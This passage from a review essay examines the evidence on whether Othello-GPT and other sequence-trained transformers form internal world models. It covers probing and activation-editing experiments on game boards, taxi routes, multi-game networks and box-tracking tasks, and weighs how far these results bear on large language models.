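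A second experiment let each network continue games with its own top choices, but replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. With half its moves replaced at random, the synthetic network still completed 99% of games without an illegal move. When the replacements were the legal moves to which it assigned the lowest probability, it completed 97%. The championship network completed every game legally when none of its moves were replaced, but only 66% with 1% replaced and 5% with 10% replaced.

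The comparison is somewhat unfair to the championship network. It learned to predict what good players do, so it might give a legal but foolish move a probability below 1%, which the test counts as rejecting the move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes tests with adversarial sequences partly to avoid such sensitive thresholds. The experiment with replaced moves has no threshold, but it pushes the network into positions that good players would avoid. Even so, a network that had learned the rules of Othello would still predict legal moves in those positions.

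Later papers have sometimes blurred the difference between the two networks. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* cites the 2024 tests among the evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragile, but only the championship network's world model was fragile in those tests. *From States to Dynamics* distinguishes the networks, but uses the championship network to argue that a network that has probably memorised patterns can still be near-perfect both in making legal moves and in how accurately the board can be read from it. Li and colleagues had found too many illegal moves and misread squares to call that network near-perfect on either measure.

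Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report a different kind of failure, which appears when models predict more than one move. They trained seven types of language model on the synthetic games, in versions with and without earlier training on text. Every version had an error rate below 0.1% when predicting one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% when predicting two in a row. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that one-move tests do not capture the deeper decisions that play requires. The result is puzzling because a network that predicts one legal move this well should be able to add that move to the list and predict the next equally well. It is also hard to reconcile with the performance of the original synthetic network, which completed at least 96% of whole games legally, however often the team replaced its moves. The difference may come from how Yuan and Søgaard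 generated or scored the pairs of moves.

### Routes through Manhattan

The taxi networks better illustrate how a network can predict well and have a readable state without having a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues turned taxi journeys into lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns followed a real street. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time.

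The networks often accepted different continuations after two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The network trained on random routes had a perfect compression score when the test covered only the next turn, but scored 0.50 on the full test. The street map reconstructed from its routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Random copying errors did not explain this, because adding errors to true routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

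The incoherence also had practical consequences. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of journeys when left alone, but only 66% when the team forced it onto its least favoured legal street at 1% of turns, and 6% when the team did so at 10% of turns. The team found a similar gap between performance and compression in large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole seating plan, but its compression score was 0.21. The team tested those models through prompts because it could not see their probabilities.

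The taxi results show that a network can score highly on legal next moves and yield an accurate probe without having recovered its domain. Othello-GPT, however, succeeded on the tests that the taxi network failed.

### Learning something new about the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding definition of a world model, under which a network has learned the board if it relies on the board when it learns something new. To test this, they trained the network a little further on a small set of examples and examined how it extended them to other cases.

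The paper's main example is a transformer that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. When the team trained it further to predict gravitational force, its answers fitted a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems, never Newton's.

For Othello, the team invented arbitrary properties of positions. Each small data set gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, with the same label for every list of moves that led to that board. The network trained on 100 labelled examples and then labelled other lists. Let φ(*x*) be the board that a list *x* leads to, and let *m*(*x*) be the label the network gives it after training on one of these data sets. The test has two scores, based on averages over 100 data sets:

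respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

The first score is high if the network gives the same label to move lists that lead to the same board, such as "E3, F3, F4" and "F4, F3, E3". The second is high if its labels for different boards vary independently. The team rescaled both so that 0 means no information about the board and 1 means a perfect score.

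The researchers tested a 12-layer transformer that they had trained on 20 million games, not the original Othello-GPT. Its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. Given small data sets, it scored 0.70 for respecting state (treating different routes to the same board alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing state (treating different boards differently). A transformer with random starting weights, given the same data sets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network better at respecting state, and had made it more likely to treat different boards as the same.

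Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was merging different boards that had the same legal next moves, such as the boards after E3 and F4. To check, they split the second score by whether the boards allowed the same moves. It was 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves, but only 0.46 for different boards that allowed the same moves. The other four types of network they tested showed the same pattern. In a related experiment, they trained networks to output the whole board, and the incorrect boards often still had the right set of legal moves.

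These scores provide little evidence about the middle of a game, because all the lists came from 210 ten-move openings that reorder the moves leading to a single board. The scores also depend on the amount of new training. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing state rose to 0.85, while its score for respecting state fell to 0.58. A network can represent the board and still base its labels on something else, such as the last move, which is an easy cue and differs between the lists E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3.

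The network trained to predict moves also did better on more natural tasks in the paper's own tests. When networks were trained to say which colour had more discs, the transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. For comparing the number of black discs in the top and bottom halves of the board, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Counting discs requires knowing the colours of discs that have no bearing on the next move. Learning to predict legal moves had evidently given the network much of this information, or at least made it much easier to learn.

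### What legality requires

Defenders of the world-model reading can reply that the network did what it was trained to do, which was to predict legal moves. That training did not directly favor keeping information about the board that had no effect on which moves were legal next.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* develops this reply and tests it on a newly trained Othello network. Linear probes were more accurate on squares that affected the next legal moves than on squares that did not. But the network still represented the squares that did not matter yet, and the paper traces this to two indirect effects of training. One is that later predictions can use what the network computed at earlier moves, so training rewards it for computing information before it is needed. The other is that a transformer applies the same weights at every point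 in the list of moves. If it learns to work out the colour of D4 for positions where that colour matters, it will tend to work it out elsewhere too.

The paper retraces the network's training to estimate how much each of these effects pushed the network's record of a square towards its final form. For squares with no bearing on the next move, the direct effect of predicting that move was indistinguishable from zero. Shared weights contributed most, and preparation for later moves contributed less. The combined push was clearly weaker for these squares (95% interval 4.4 to 10.1) than for squares that affected the next move (12.1 to 19.1).

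This helps to reconcile the two sets of tests by Vafa and colleagues. A network that confuses the boards after E3 and F4 need not go wrong later, because a transformer can consult the whole list of moves again at every turn instead of relying on a single summary of the position. It could treat the two openings alike when predicting White's reply and still use the list, two moves later, to determine that F4 is occupied. A network can therefore recover the full set of legal games even if it sometimes treats different boards as the same.

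The reply is a good explanation of why the network merges boards, but it also means that a network can recover the set of legal games without a full record of the board. It doesn't even have to represent who won, because no moves can follow once the board is full, whatever the colours of the discs. Anyone who wants a world model that will serve for new questions, as Vafa and colleagues did in 2025, therefore has reason to want more than legality requires. Under the definition that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, the network has to contain and use a record of the board, and a record that is less accurate for some squares can still qualify. The reply doesn't work for the championship network, because its failures included illegal moves.

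### Several sets of rules in one network

If a network keeps what its training rewards, training it on more than one game should show which parts of its knowledge concern the board and which concern the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of about the same design as Othello-GPT on pairs of Othello variants, using 20 million random games of each variant. They use "world model" in the representational sense, to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the game, so their experiments again use probes.

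Each variant has a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how a move changes the board. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in an enclosed row turn over, so the middle disc in a row of three keeps its color. In DelFlank, the discs start spread out, a player may move next to any disc of their own, and enclosed discs disappear. Iago is ordinary Othello with the tokens scrambled, so the token for one square stands for another.

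The networks learned both games in each pair almost perfectly. Every network scored above 0.98, on a scale where 1 means its probabilities matched the ideal ones and 0 means it did no better than guessing. The networks also used much the same representation of the board for both games. Chawla and colleagues edited this representation in one game along the directions of a probe trained on the other, and this changed the predictions nearly as well as using the probe trained on the same game.

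The probes for ordinary Othello and for Iago had an average similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation of the activation space at each layer, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes treated the same way. The team then rotated activations from ordinary games partway through the computation and got nearly perfect predictions of the corresponding Iago moves from almost any layer. The structure of the representation therefore did not depend on which token stood for which square.

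Sharing a board between two games is difficult when the same moves are legal in both but lead to different boards. This happens often with ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, and the network kept track of both boards, with separate information on the squares where they differed. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of its eight layers determined which rules it applied. Chawla and colleagues measured the probability the network gave to moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Moves legal in ordinary Othello received 48% of that probability before any intervention, 68% when they pushed these components one way, and 1% when they pushed them the other way.

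These interventions show that a network can represent boards in one way while applying different rules for changing them. This comes closer to the abstraction Mitchell demands than anything in the original experiments, but the networks had been trained on millions of games under both sets of rules. The experiments do not test whether a network trained only on ordinary Othello could learn a new rule quickly.

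Training on ordinary Othello and DelFlank had a different result, which fits the defenders' reply. Only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games are expected to still be legal in ordinary Othello by move 10. On move lists that were legal in both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy, while the DelFlank probe was only 67% accurate. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank figure to 77%, so the network could still compute some of that board, even though doing so on such lists would almost never have improved its predictions in training.

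## The inference from a small game model to large language models

How well a network tracks a board depends on what its training rewards, and a large language model's training rewards something quite different from legal Othello moves. People still use Othello-GPT in arguments about large language models, and they do so in three ways:

- **Counterexample:** Othello-GPT refutes the claim that next-token training can never produce a representation of hidden state, meaning facts that no token mentions, such as the colour of the disc on D4.
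- **Induction:** Othello-GPT has such a representation, so large language models probably have them too.
- **Explanation:** World models best account for what large language models can do.

Othello-GPT can serve as a counterexample even if Othello has little in common with English. The inductive argument from Othello-GPT to large language models works only if Othello and English are alike in the relevant respects, and the explanatory argument works only if rival explanations fail.

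### The counterexample

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that training on next-token prediction never produces an internal model of what the tokens describe. Othello-GPT learned only by predicting the next token, yet its activations encode the state of the board, and editing that encoding changes its predictions as the rules require. This argument does not depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the game.

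It is harder to find someone who clearly held the refuted claim. In his essay for The Gradient, Kenneth Li describes researchers who think it "fundamentally impossible" for models trained this way to learn meanings, and who attribute their performance to memorised surface statistics. But Bender and Koller's case against learning meaning from text does not depend on what a network can represent internally. Nanda was already convinced that next-token training could produce world models. He also thought it clear that transformers do more than store correlations, partly because researchers had found "induction heads", components that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

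Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the common inference that a system has no model of anything because it only predicts the next token. A sceptic about large language models therefore needs a further reason, specific to text or to those models. There are several good candidates, and they also weaken the induction from Othello-GPT to large language models.

### How far the induction reaches

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) has a section on language models as implicit world models, which cites Othello-GPT as evidence that models trained on game sequences have developed such representations. The paper claims only that predictive models "may" acquire knowledge of their environment in this way. How much the Othello result should raise a reader's confidence that models trained on text do so depends on why the reader doubted it before.

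Let *H* be the hypothesis that large language models generally represent the hidden state of the situations they process text about, and let *E* be the Othello result. By Bayes' rule,

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)]

The ratio in the first square brackets is the strength of the evidence. Someone who doubted *H* because they thought next-token training could not produce such representations would have found *E* very surprising, so for them the ratio is large and they should change their mind a good deal. Someone who doubted *H* because they thought shortcuts were good enough for predicting most text could have expected Othello-GPT to learn the board, since shortcuts do badly in Othello. For them the ratio is close to 1, and the result should hardly change their mind.

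The induction is therefore weakest against sceptics whose doubts concern the differences between Othello and text.

### What the sequence determines

In the synthetic games, the board and the player to move contain everything in the list of moves that helps to predict the next one. Li calls the board a "sufficient statistic" for this reason. If *s* is the list of moves and *b* is the resulting board with the player to move,

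P(next move | *s*) = P(next move | *b*)

The list also determines *b* completely. A text rarely determines the situation it describes. "The letter arrived on Tuesday" leaves open who sent it, who delivered it and which Tuesday it was. If *w* stands for a possible situation, an ideal predictor averages over all the situations that the text allows:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(*w* | text) × P(next word | *w*, text)

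where the sum runs over every *w*. The predictor doesn't have to settle on one situation. It may not have to represent the situations separately either, if it can get nearly the same probabilities from the wording.

Chawla and colleagues studied a version of this sum with only two terms. They trained networks on an equal mixture of two Othello variants, so a list of moves could be legal in both games but lead to a different board in each. The best prediction weights the legal moves on each board by the probability of that game. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, in which only the outermost discs of an enclosed row turn over, a probe could read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy from the fifth layer onwards. In the last layer, the difference between the network's records of a square in the two games closely matched how often the square's state differed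 between the games (*R*² = 0.95).

So uncertainty about the state does not by itself prevent a network from representing it. But this network had to account for only two possible boards, each determined by the moves and one set of rules. According to the study, ordinary training text contains many more systems of rules, none of them stated. The study did not test unequal mixtures or mixtures of more than two games.

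*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) treats Othello as the strongest case for structure learned from sequences alone, because the record of moves encodes the hidden state completely. Reynolds does not think Othello is evidence about domains where the relevant state is missing from the record. For example, a model cannot learn what a thermometer reads today from old text, however much of it is used in training.

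### What the penalty rewards

Suppose a predictor is given the moves E3 and D3 but does not track the colour of D4. If D4 is white, Black has five legal moves. If D4 is black, Black has six, four of which are the same. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over all seven candidates has an average penalty of log 7, or about 1.95 in natural logarithms. A predictor that correctly tracks D4 as white has a penalty of log 5, or about 1.61. Colour mistakes add penalties like this throughout the game, so training keeps pushing the network to get the colours right.

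Ordinary prose puts much less pressure on a model to track the situation it describes than Othello games do. In a story where someone puts her keys in a drawer and goes to bed, grammar and common phrases help to predict most of the following words. Only a few depend on where the keys are, perhaps the one after "she opened the". A model that loses track of the keys will predict those few words worse, but this adds only a tiny amount to its total loss for the story.

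Nanda was agnostic about whether Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, had a real model of the chess board, though it could apparently play legal moves. Chess pieces, unlike Othello discs, never change colour, so a network can often find a piece by looking up the last move that mentions it and copying the square from there. He expects language models to form world models sometimes, but only when these reduce the training loss enough to justify the capacity they use and the model is large enough to have that capacity.

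### Data and capacity

Li and colleagues' 20 million synthetic games, at about 60 moves each, contain some 1.2 billion moves on a board of 64 squares. Almost all the games fill the board, so the token for each playable square occurs about 20 million times. The games are a tiny fraction of those possible, but they show the rules in practically every combination that random play produces, and every move is legal.

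Few subjects get as much coverage in text as Othello gets in Othello-GPT's training data, and that coverage includes mistakes, lies and fiction. A small town may appear in only a dozen sentences, two of which contradict each other. Large language models train on far more data in total, but that data is spread across everything people write about.

Othello-GPT also has ample capacity for its task. Nanda estimates that it uses 128 of its 512 activation dimensions to represent the board. He thinks it probably has more parameters than it needs, while language models always have fewer than they could use. A large language model could not devote a quarter of its activation dimensions to each game, building or family that a text might mention.

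It is less clear what this difference implies. A network with spare capacity can represent the board in detail, but it can also store thousands of special-purpose rules, like those that seem to compute much of Othello-GPT's board representation. A network with little spare capacity is under more pressure to learn one compact representation that serves many purposes. The size of Othello-GPT is therefore a reason to be cautious about generalising in either direction.

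### The championship games as a test

The original experiment also used championship games, which are closer to text in some ways because people produced them while pursuing their own aims. Li and colleagues combined 7,605 games from one website with 132,921 from another and trained on 80% of them, or about 112,000 games. The synthetic set was almost 180 times as large.

The championship network had the same design as the synthetic one and was also trained to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, about three times in a 60-move game. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of the squares, about six per board. The network had probably learned part of the board, but much less than the synthetic network had.

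Next-token training on accurate game records therefore does not guarantee an accurate internal board. This is a serious problem for an inductive argument that rests only on how large language models are trained. Nanda suggests that the network could use rough heuristics, which required fewer resources but performed worse.

The two sets of games differ in both quantity and kind, though, so either could explain the championship network's weaker results.

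Yuan and Søgaard's results help to separate the two. They trained seven types of language model, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters each, on varying numbers of games from both sets, with and without earlier training on text. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of illegal moves among the seven.

| Training games | No earlier training on text | Earlier training on text |
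|---|---|---|
| Human, 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 4.8–19.7% |
| Human, all (about 113,000) | 3.6–5.7% | 3.3–13.7% |
| Random, 20,000 | 23.7–37.8% | 25.4–41.5% |
| Random, 200,000 | 13.6–21.2% | 18.2–45.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 7.7–16.3% | 7.6–16.6% |
| Random, all (about 24 million) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, every model made fewer illegal moves if the games were human than if they were random. Most of the models still made more errors after 2 million random games than after about 113,000 human games. So the championship network's illegal moves are probably explained better by the small number of games it was trained on than by the fact that humans played them.

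This does not mean that networks learn the board better from human games. Good players return to familiar openings and choose from a narrower range of moves, so a network can often find a legal move by predicting a common one. Each model in the table was also tested only on the kind of game it had trained on. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a few of the original championship network's moves with random legal ones, it often went on to make illegal moves, which suggests that it relied heavily on familiar play.

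A cleaner experiment would train one network on 112,000 random games and another on 20 million games between strong computer players, then probe and edit both. If the network trained on strong games represented the board poorly, the cause would be the kind of data, which would weaken the inference to large language models, since people also write text with aims in mind. If it represented the board nearly perfectly, the championship result would be weak evidence about large language models, which rarely lack data overall.

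### What earlier training on text added

The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* presented Yuan and Søgaard's study as evidence about large language models. Some of the networks in the study were large language models before they were trained on Othello. But when the networks were trained on all the random games, the earlier training on text made no visible difference.

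With less data, the earlier training on text usually hurt performance. Across the four smaller sets of random games, models with that training did worse than the same models without it in 24 of 28 comparisons. After 200,000 random games, for example, Llama-2 made illegal moves 33.4% of the time with training on text and 16.9% without it. Mistral was the main exception, doing better with training on text in three of its four comparisons.

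Yuan and Søgaard also trained the models in different ways. For Llama-2 and Mistral, they trained only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. If they did the same for the versions without earlier training, most of the weights in those versions stayed random, which would make the comparisons for these two models hard to interpret.

These results show little about what the models had learned from text, since a network that represents the board after millions of Othello games may have learned to do so from the games. Researchers would have to examine Llama-2 before it saw the games to find out whether text had given it a model of anything. The poor performance doesn't count against world models learned from text either. The moves were arbitrary tokens in a vocabulary of 60, so the models may have had no way to connect them with anything they had read about boards and discs. The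 Decoder concludes that learning the board does not depend on knowledge of language. That seems right, and it is also why the study offers so little support for the inference from games to text.

The evidence that the larger networks represent the board is also weaker than for Othello-GPT, because Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations. They took the activations of two networks at the same points in the same games, found a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the direction of the second network's. They also tried finding the map without specifying which activations were paired. The scores they list range from 69.2% to 97.2%, although they mention accuracy of up to 99% in the abstract. They consider this much stronger evidence for the world-model hypothesis than the earlier probes.

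That is hard to accept, because the method compares networks with each other, not with the board. All the networks had trained on only 20,000 games. The highest score was for Bart and Mistral on random games, when 31.7% of Bart's moves and 34.4% of Mistral's were still illegal. Their activations may be alike because both networks had learned the same incomplete shortcuts. In some examples, a network's representation of a square was closest to that of a neighbouring square, which does suggest that it had learned some of the board's geometry.

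The study does strengthen the counterexample by showing that networks of several designs and sizes can learn to make legal moves from the games alone.

### World models as an explanation

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng relies on both the induction and the fact that models trained on English instructions can follow instructions in other languages. Othello-GPT supports his argument by showing that a transformer can learn and use a world model. The result makes world models a realistic candidate explanation but does nothing to rule out others.

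Ng's example has a plausible rival explanation. Words and their translations appear in similar contexts, and many texts in different languages share names, numerals and computer code. A network could therefore represent an instruction in French much as it does the same instruction in English. Further training on the English version would then carry over to the French, whether or not the network had a model of what the instruction was about.

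An Othello experiment suggests that world models would not be enough to explain the transfer anyway. Training on ordinary Othello and on Iago, the same game with scrambled tokens, is a little like training on two languages. Chawla and colleagues used a rotation to line up the network's two representations of the board. Without it, activations from ordinary games predicted the corresponding Iago moves far worse than guessing would. So a network can model the same world through two vocabularies without transferring what it does in one to the other. Chawla and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Hua and colleagues of Othello in several vocabularies, which found that the representations lined up only if the vocabularies shared some tokens.

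Ng's example therefore mainly requires an explanation of why the two languages line up, and shared tokens and similar contexts might provide one. A better example would be a task in which the likely shortcuts and a world model lead to different answers. Li and colleagues created such cases for Othello by editing the network's internal representation of the board into positions that no sequence of moves could produce, but Ng offers no comparable case for text.

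The argument from explanation gets stronger as a model succeeds at more tasks that no single shortcut covers. Nanda thinks it should be obvious from talking to language models that they learn more than statistical correlations. This may well be right, but induction heads and much else also go beyond correlations and still fall short of a world model.

### Larger models and richer text

Defenders of the induction can reply that some of these differences favour large language models. A small network with little data may learn only rough rules, while a larger one can keep improving its predictions after the easy gains have run out. Nanda finds it plausible that a sufficiently large language model will learn a world model for any task where one would help it gain the last bit of accuracy. In the tests by Yuan and Søgaard, larger versions of each model made fewer illegal moves than smaller ones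 after the same 20,000 games. That result fits the reply, though it measures the legality of moves rather than how well the models represent the board.

Text also describes the same things in many ways. A map, a timetable and a novel may all give information about where a city's stations are, and one representation of the city would help with all of them. Chawla and colleagues found this kind of sharing in small networks that learned two games with different rules. The networks used much the same representation of the board for both games, and learning both lowered their performance by only about half a percent. A large language model may benefit even more from sharing, because it has many more subjects to cover with limited capacity.

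The Othello-GPT results make it reasonable to expect large language models to have some world models, but they aren't enough to estimate how many, how accurate they are, or how often the language models use them. A language model could represent the layout of Paris quite well and still rely on shortcuts when reasoning about a seating plan. The network trained on championship games, which represented the board with only partial accuracy, may be a better guide to large language models than the one trained on synthetic games.

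From this, Reynolds predicts that evidence of world models will be strongest where the text encodes the relevant facts and training penalizes mistakes about them. He expects weaker evidence where success depends on facts missing from the text, fresh measurements or changing local conditions. He accepts that successful transfer to those cases would count against his view.

Neither correct answers nor mistakes in conversation can show whether a large language model has a world model. Mistakes are inconclusive because, as Nanda warns, a world model would probably be one circuit among many, so a prompt could easily trigger a different circuit and produce an answer that contradicts the world model.

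Applying the methods of the Othello experiments to models trained on text would provide the decisive evidence. Researchers would choose situations whose state they know but the text leaves partly implicit, read that state from the model's activations, and edit it to see whether the model's answers change to match. To support a claim about what large language models generally do, they would have to choose the situations before knowing which ones worked. Li and colleagues suggested starting with language models whose training data included game transcripts, or with sentences that a program generates from a world it controls.

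Researchers could also test the inference by making Othello more like text. They could leave moves out of the records, add illegal ones, mix the games with unrelated material or shrink the network, changing one thing at a time to see when the board can no longer be read from the network or stops affecting its predictions. Chawla and colleagues have made a start with their mixed games. If the board survived most of these changes, a sceptic would find it harder to dismiss Othello-GPT as a special case. If a few illegal moves were enough to destroy it, the induction would be much weaker.

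## World models in networks trained on natural text

Researchers were looking for hidden state inside text-trained models as early as 2021, a year before Othello-GPT. Some of their findings come close to the Othello result, while others only resemble it. A finding is closer if the researchers edited what they had read from the activations and saw the model's output change to match. It is also closer if they had read a state that changes as the text goes on, such as what is in a box, rather than a fixed fact, such as where Paris is, because the Othello board changes with every move.

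### Beakers, colours and cities

The closest early match to Othello-GPT is *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). (Its first author is Belinda Li, not the Kenneth Li who worked on Othello-GPT.) The researchers took BART and T5, two language models pretrained on ordinary text, and trained them further on descriptions of two small worlds. In Alchemy, people give instructions for pouring, draining and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. TextWorld is a text adventure in which the player opens chests and picks up keys. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict from the models' activations whether statements such as "the chest is empty" were true.

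For T5, the probe got every statement right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld and 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy. Simple guesses, such as assuming that nothing had changed, would have got at most 81.8% and 62.7%. The probe recovered the complete situation much less often, in 53.8% of cases in TextWorld and 14.3% in Alchemy. T5 did nearly as well without the further training, so most of the information about individual objects came from ordinary text.

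Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations. They wrote two Alchemy texts that began with the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second. They then copied the second beaker's activations from the second run into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the edit 75.4% of T5's next instructions were consistent with both being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts. This is a smaller version of the Othello-GPT edits that produced boards no game can reach, and it confirms that the model was using a record of a changing state. That record was far less accurate than Othello-GPT's, and the worlds contained only a handful of objects.

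The other early studies concern stored knowledge. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares how BERT and two similar models represent common colour words with how people perceive the colours. In BERT, as in human vision, violet is close to purple and pink and far from olive and grey. A linear map from BERT's representations to a standard colour space scored up to 0.76, measured as the share of variation explained beyond what shuffled colours allow. But fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.72. Both of the study's methods measure how well two spaces match, and neither involves an intervention.

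In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of places and historical figures to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes explained 91% of the variation (*R*²) in the coordinates of places around the world, but only 36% for locations within New York City. They explained 84% of the variation in years of death.

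Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a good map even if the model recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are from its own training data. They therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places there. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned something like coordinates.

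Their interventions were narrower than those on Othello-GPT. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they set the activity of a single neuron that tracks release dates, and this changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book, so the model evidently uses that neuron. But they did not move a city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about the city's climate and neighbours changed accordingly. They also write that such representations are not in themselves a dynamic causal world model, only an ingredient of one.

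### Maps from word associations

A successful probe for places also has an alternative explanation that hardly arises in Othello. Words for neighbouring places appear in similar contexts because the places share languages, food and weather. A model could therefore give them similar representations without having built a map.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on the datasets of places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released. He replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, each a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words a word occurs with. For a name of several words, he averaged the vectors, so no network processed the name. Linear probes on these vectors reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

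Llama-2's scores of 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates are clearly better, but Barenholtz finds that the advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within those groups, every representation he tested orders places and people poorly. Some of the gap also disappears when each place or person has its own vector, so that Paris in Texas no longer shares one with Paris in France. Such vectors, computed from Wikipedia, matched the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

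Successfully decoding the locations of places from a language model is weaker evidence of a world model than decoding Othello boards, because much of this information is available before the model does any computation. In Othello, probes failed on an untrained network, and a weighted sum of the moves played can't give the colour of a disc that has flipped several times.

The map can be real even if it comes from word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) analyses how word vectors form and argues that if a continuous hidden variable drives which words occur together, it can naturally be read off linearly. Location is plausibly such a variable. If so, word associations contain a rough map because geography shaped the text, and "surface statistics" and "a model of the world" are no longer clear alternatives. Only interventions can show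 whether a language model uses its map, and Barenholtz leaves causal findings outside the scope of his comparison.

### What is in Box 3?

The recent studies most similar to the Othello work are about changing states. Several use a test that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The model has to supply the contents, and as with the disc on D4, no single sentence gives the answer.

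Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how three models keep track of which objects are in which boxes. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained further on computer code. The models had to complete a sentence about one box directly, without tools or written reasoning. The team trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the last word. One set was trained to predict which of the seven boxes held each object. The other was trained to predict only whether an object was in the box being asked about.

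For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for all seven boxes were right less than 30% of the time, where guessing would give about 12%. The probes for the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team also looked for updated contents at the words that described each change and didn't find them. They conclude that the models gather the relevant information from the whole text at once, after the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes.

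In Othello-GPT, by contrast, probes can read nearly the entire board after any move. But discs all over the board can affect which moves are legal next, whereas in a text about the contents of boxes, what is in Box 5 doesn't affect a sentence about Box 1, and the model can retrieve it from the earlier text if it matters later.

The 2021 findings about beakers don't necessarily conflict with this. BART and T5 process a whole passage before generating anything, so their activations for the words that introduce a beaker can reflect a later sentence in which someone drains it. The models in the box study process text from left to right, so their activations for a word can't reflect what comes after it.

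Tang and colleagues then worked out how the models handle removals. When CodeLlama-13B reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it seems to attach a marker to the word "jar" that makes "jar" a less likely answer later, whichever box the question is about. When the team erased this marker from the activations, the model often named the jar again, although the text was the same. In the original test this shortcut always gives the right result, because each object appears in only one box. The team wrote three new kinds of text in which it should fail, with 300 examples of each, and measured how often the object wrongly disappeared from the answer:

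| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is debatable, because someone told to remove a hat from a box that never held it might reasonably wonder whether the hat is still around. In the two-pill example, which is clearer, erasing the marker brought back the missing pill in about three-quarters of the failures. The larger model did better on all three and almost perfectly on the last, so this weakness may matter less in today's much stronger models.

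Like the Othello-GPT work, the study uses both decoding and intervention, but the mechanism it confirms is mostly a shortcut. Someone who saw only the models' correct answers on the original test could easily have concluded that they kept a reliable record of the boxes.

### A swap applied at the last moment

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, report more favourable results on a simpler task. In the prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told to swap the items in Box R and Box S, then asked what Box R contains. It must answer immediately, again without written reasoning. Oh and Demberg tested four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

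One possibility is that the models rewrite the state after the swap, so that their activations then record a sock in Box R. Oh and Demberg's evidence points to something else. The models keep the original list, in which the rabbit has position 0, the sock position 1 and the toy position 2, along with some information about the swap. The swap amounts to a rule ρ for exchanging positions:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

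When the question is about Box R, the model starts from position 0, applies the rule to get position 1, and retrieves the item at that position in the original list, the sock.

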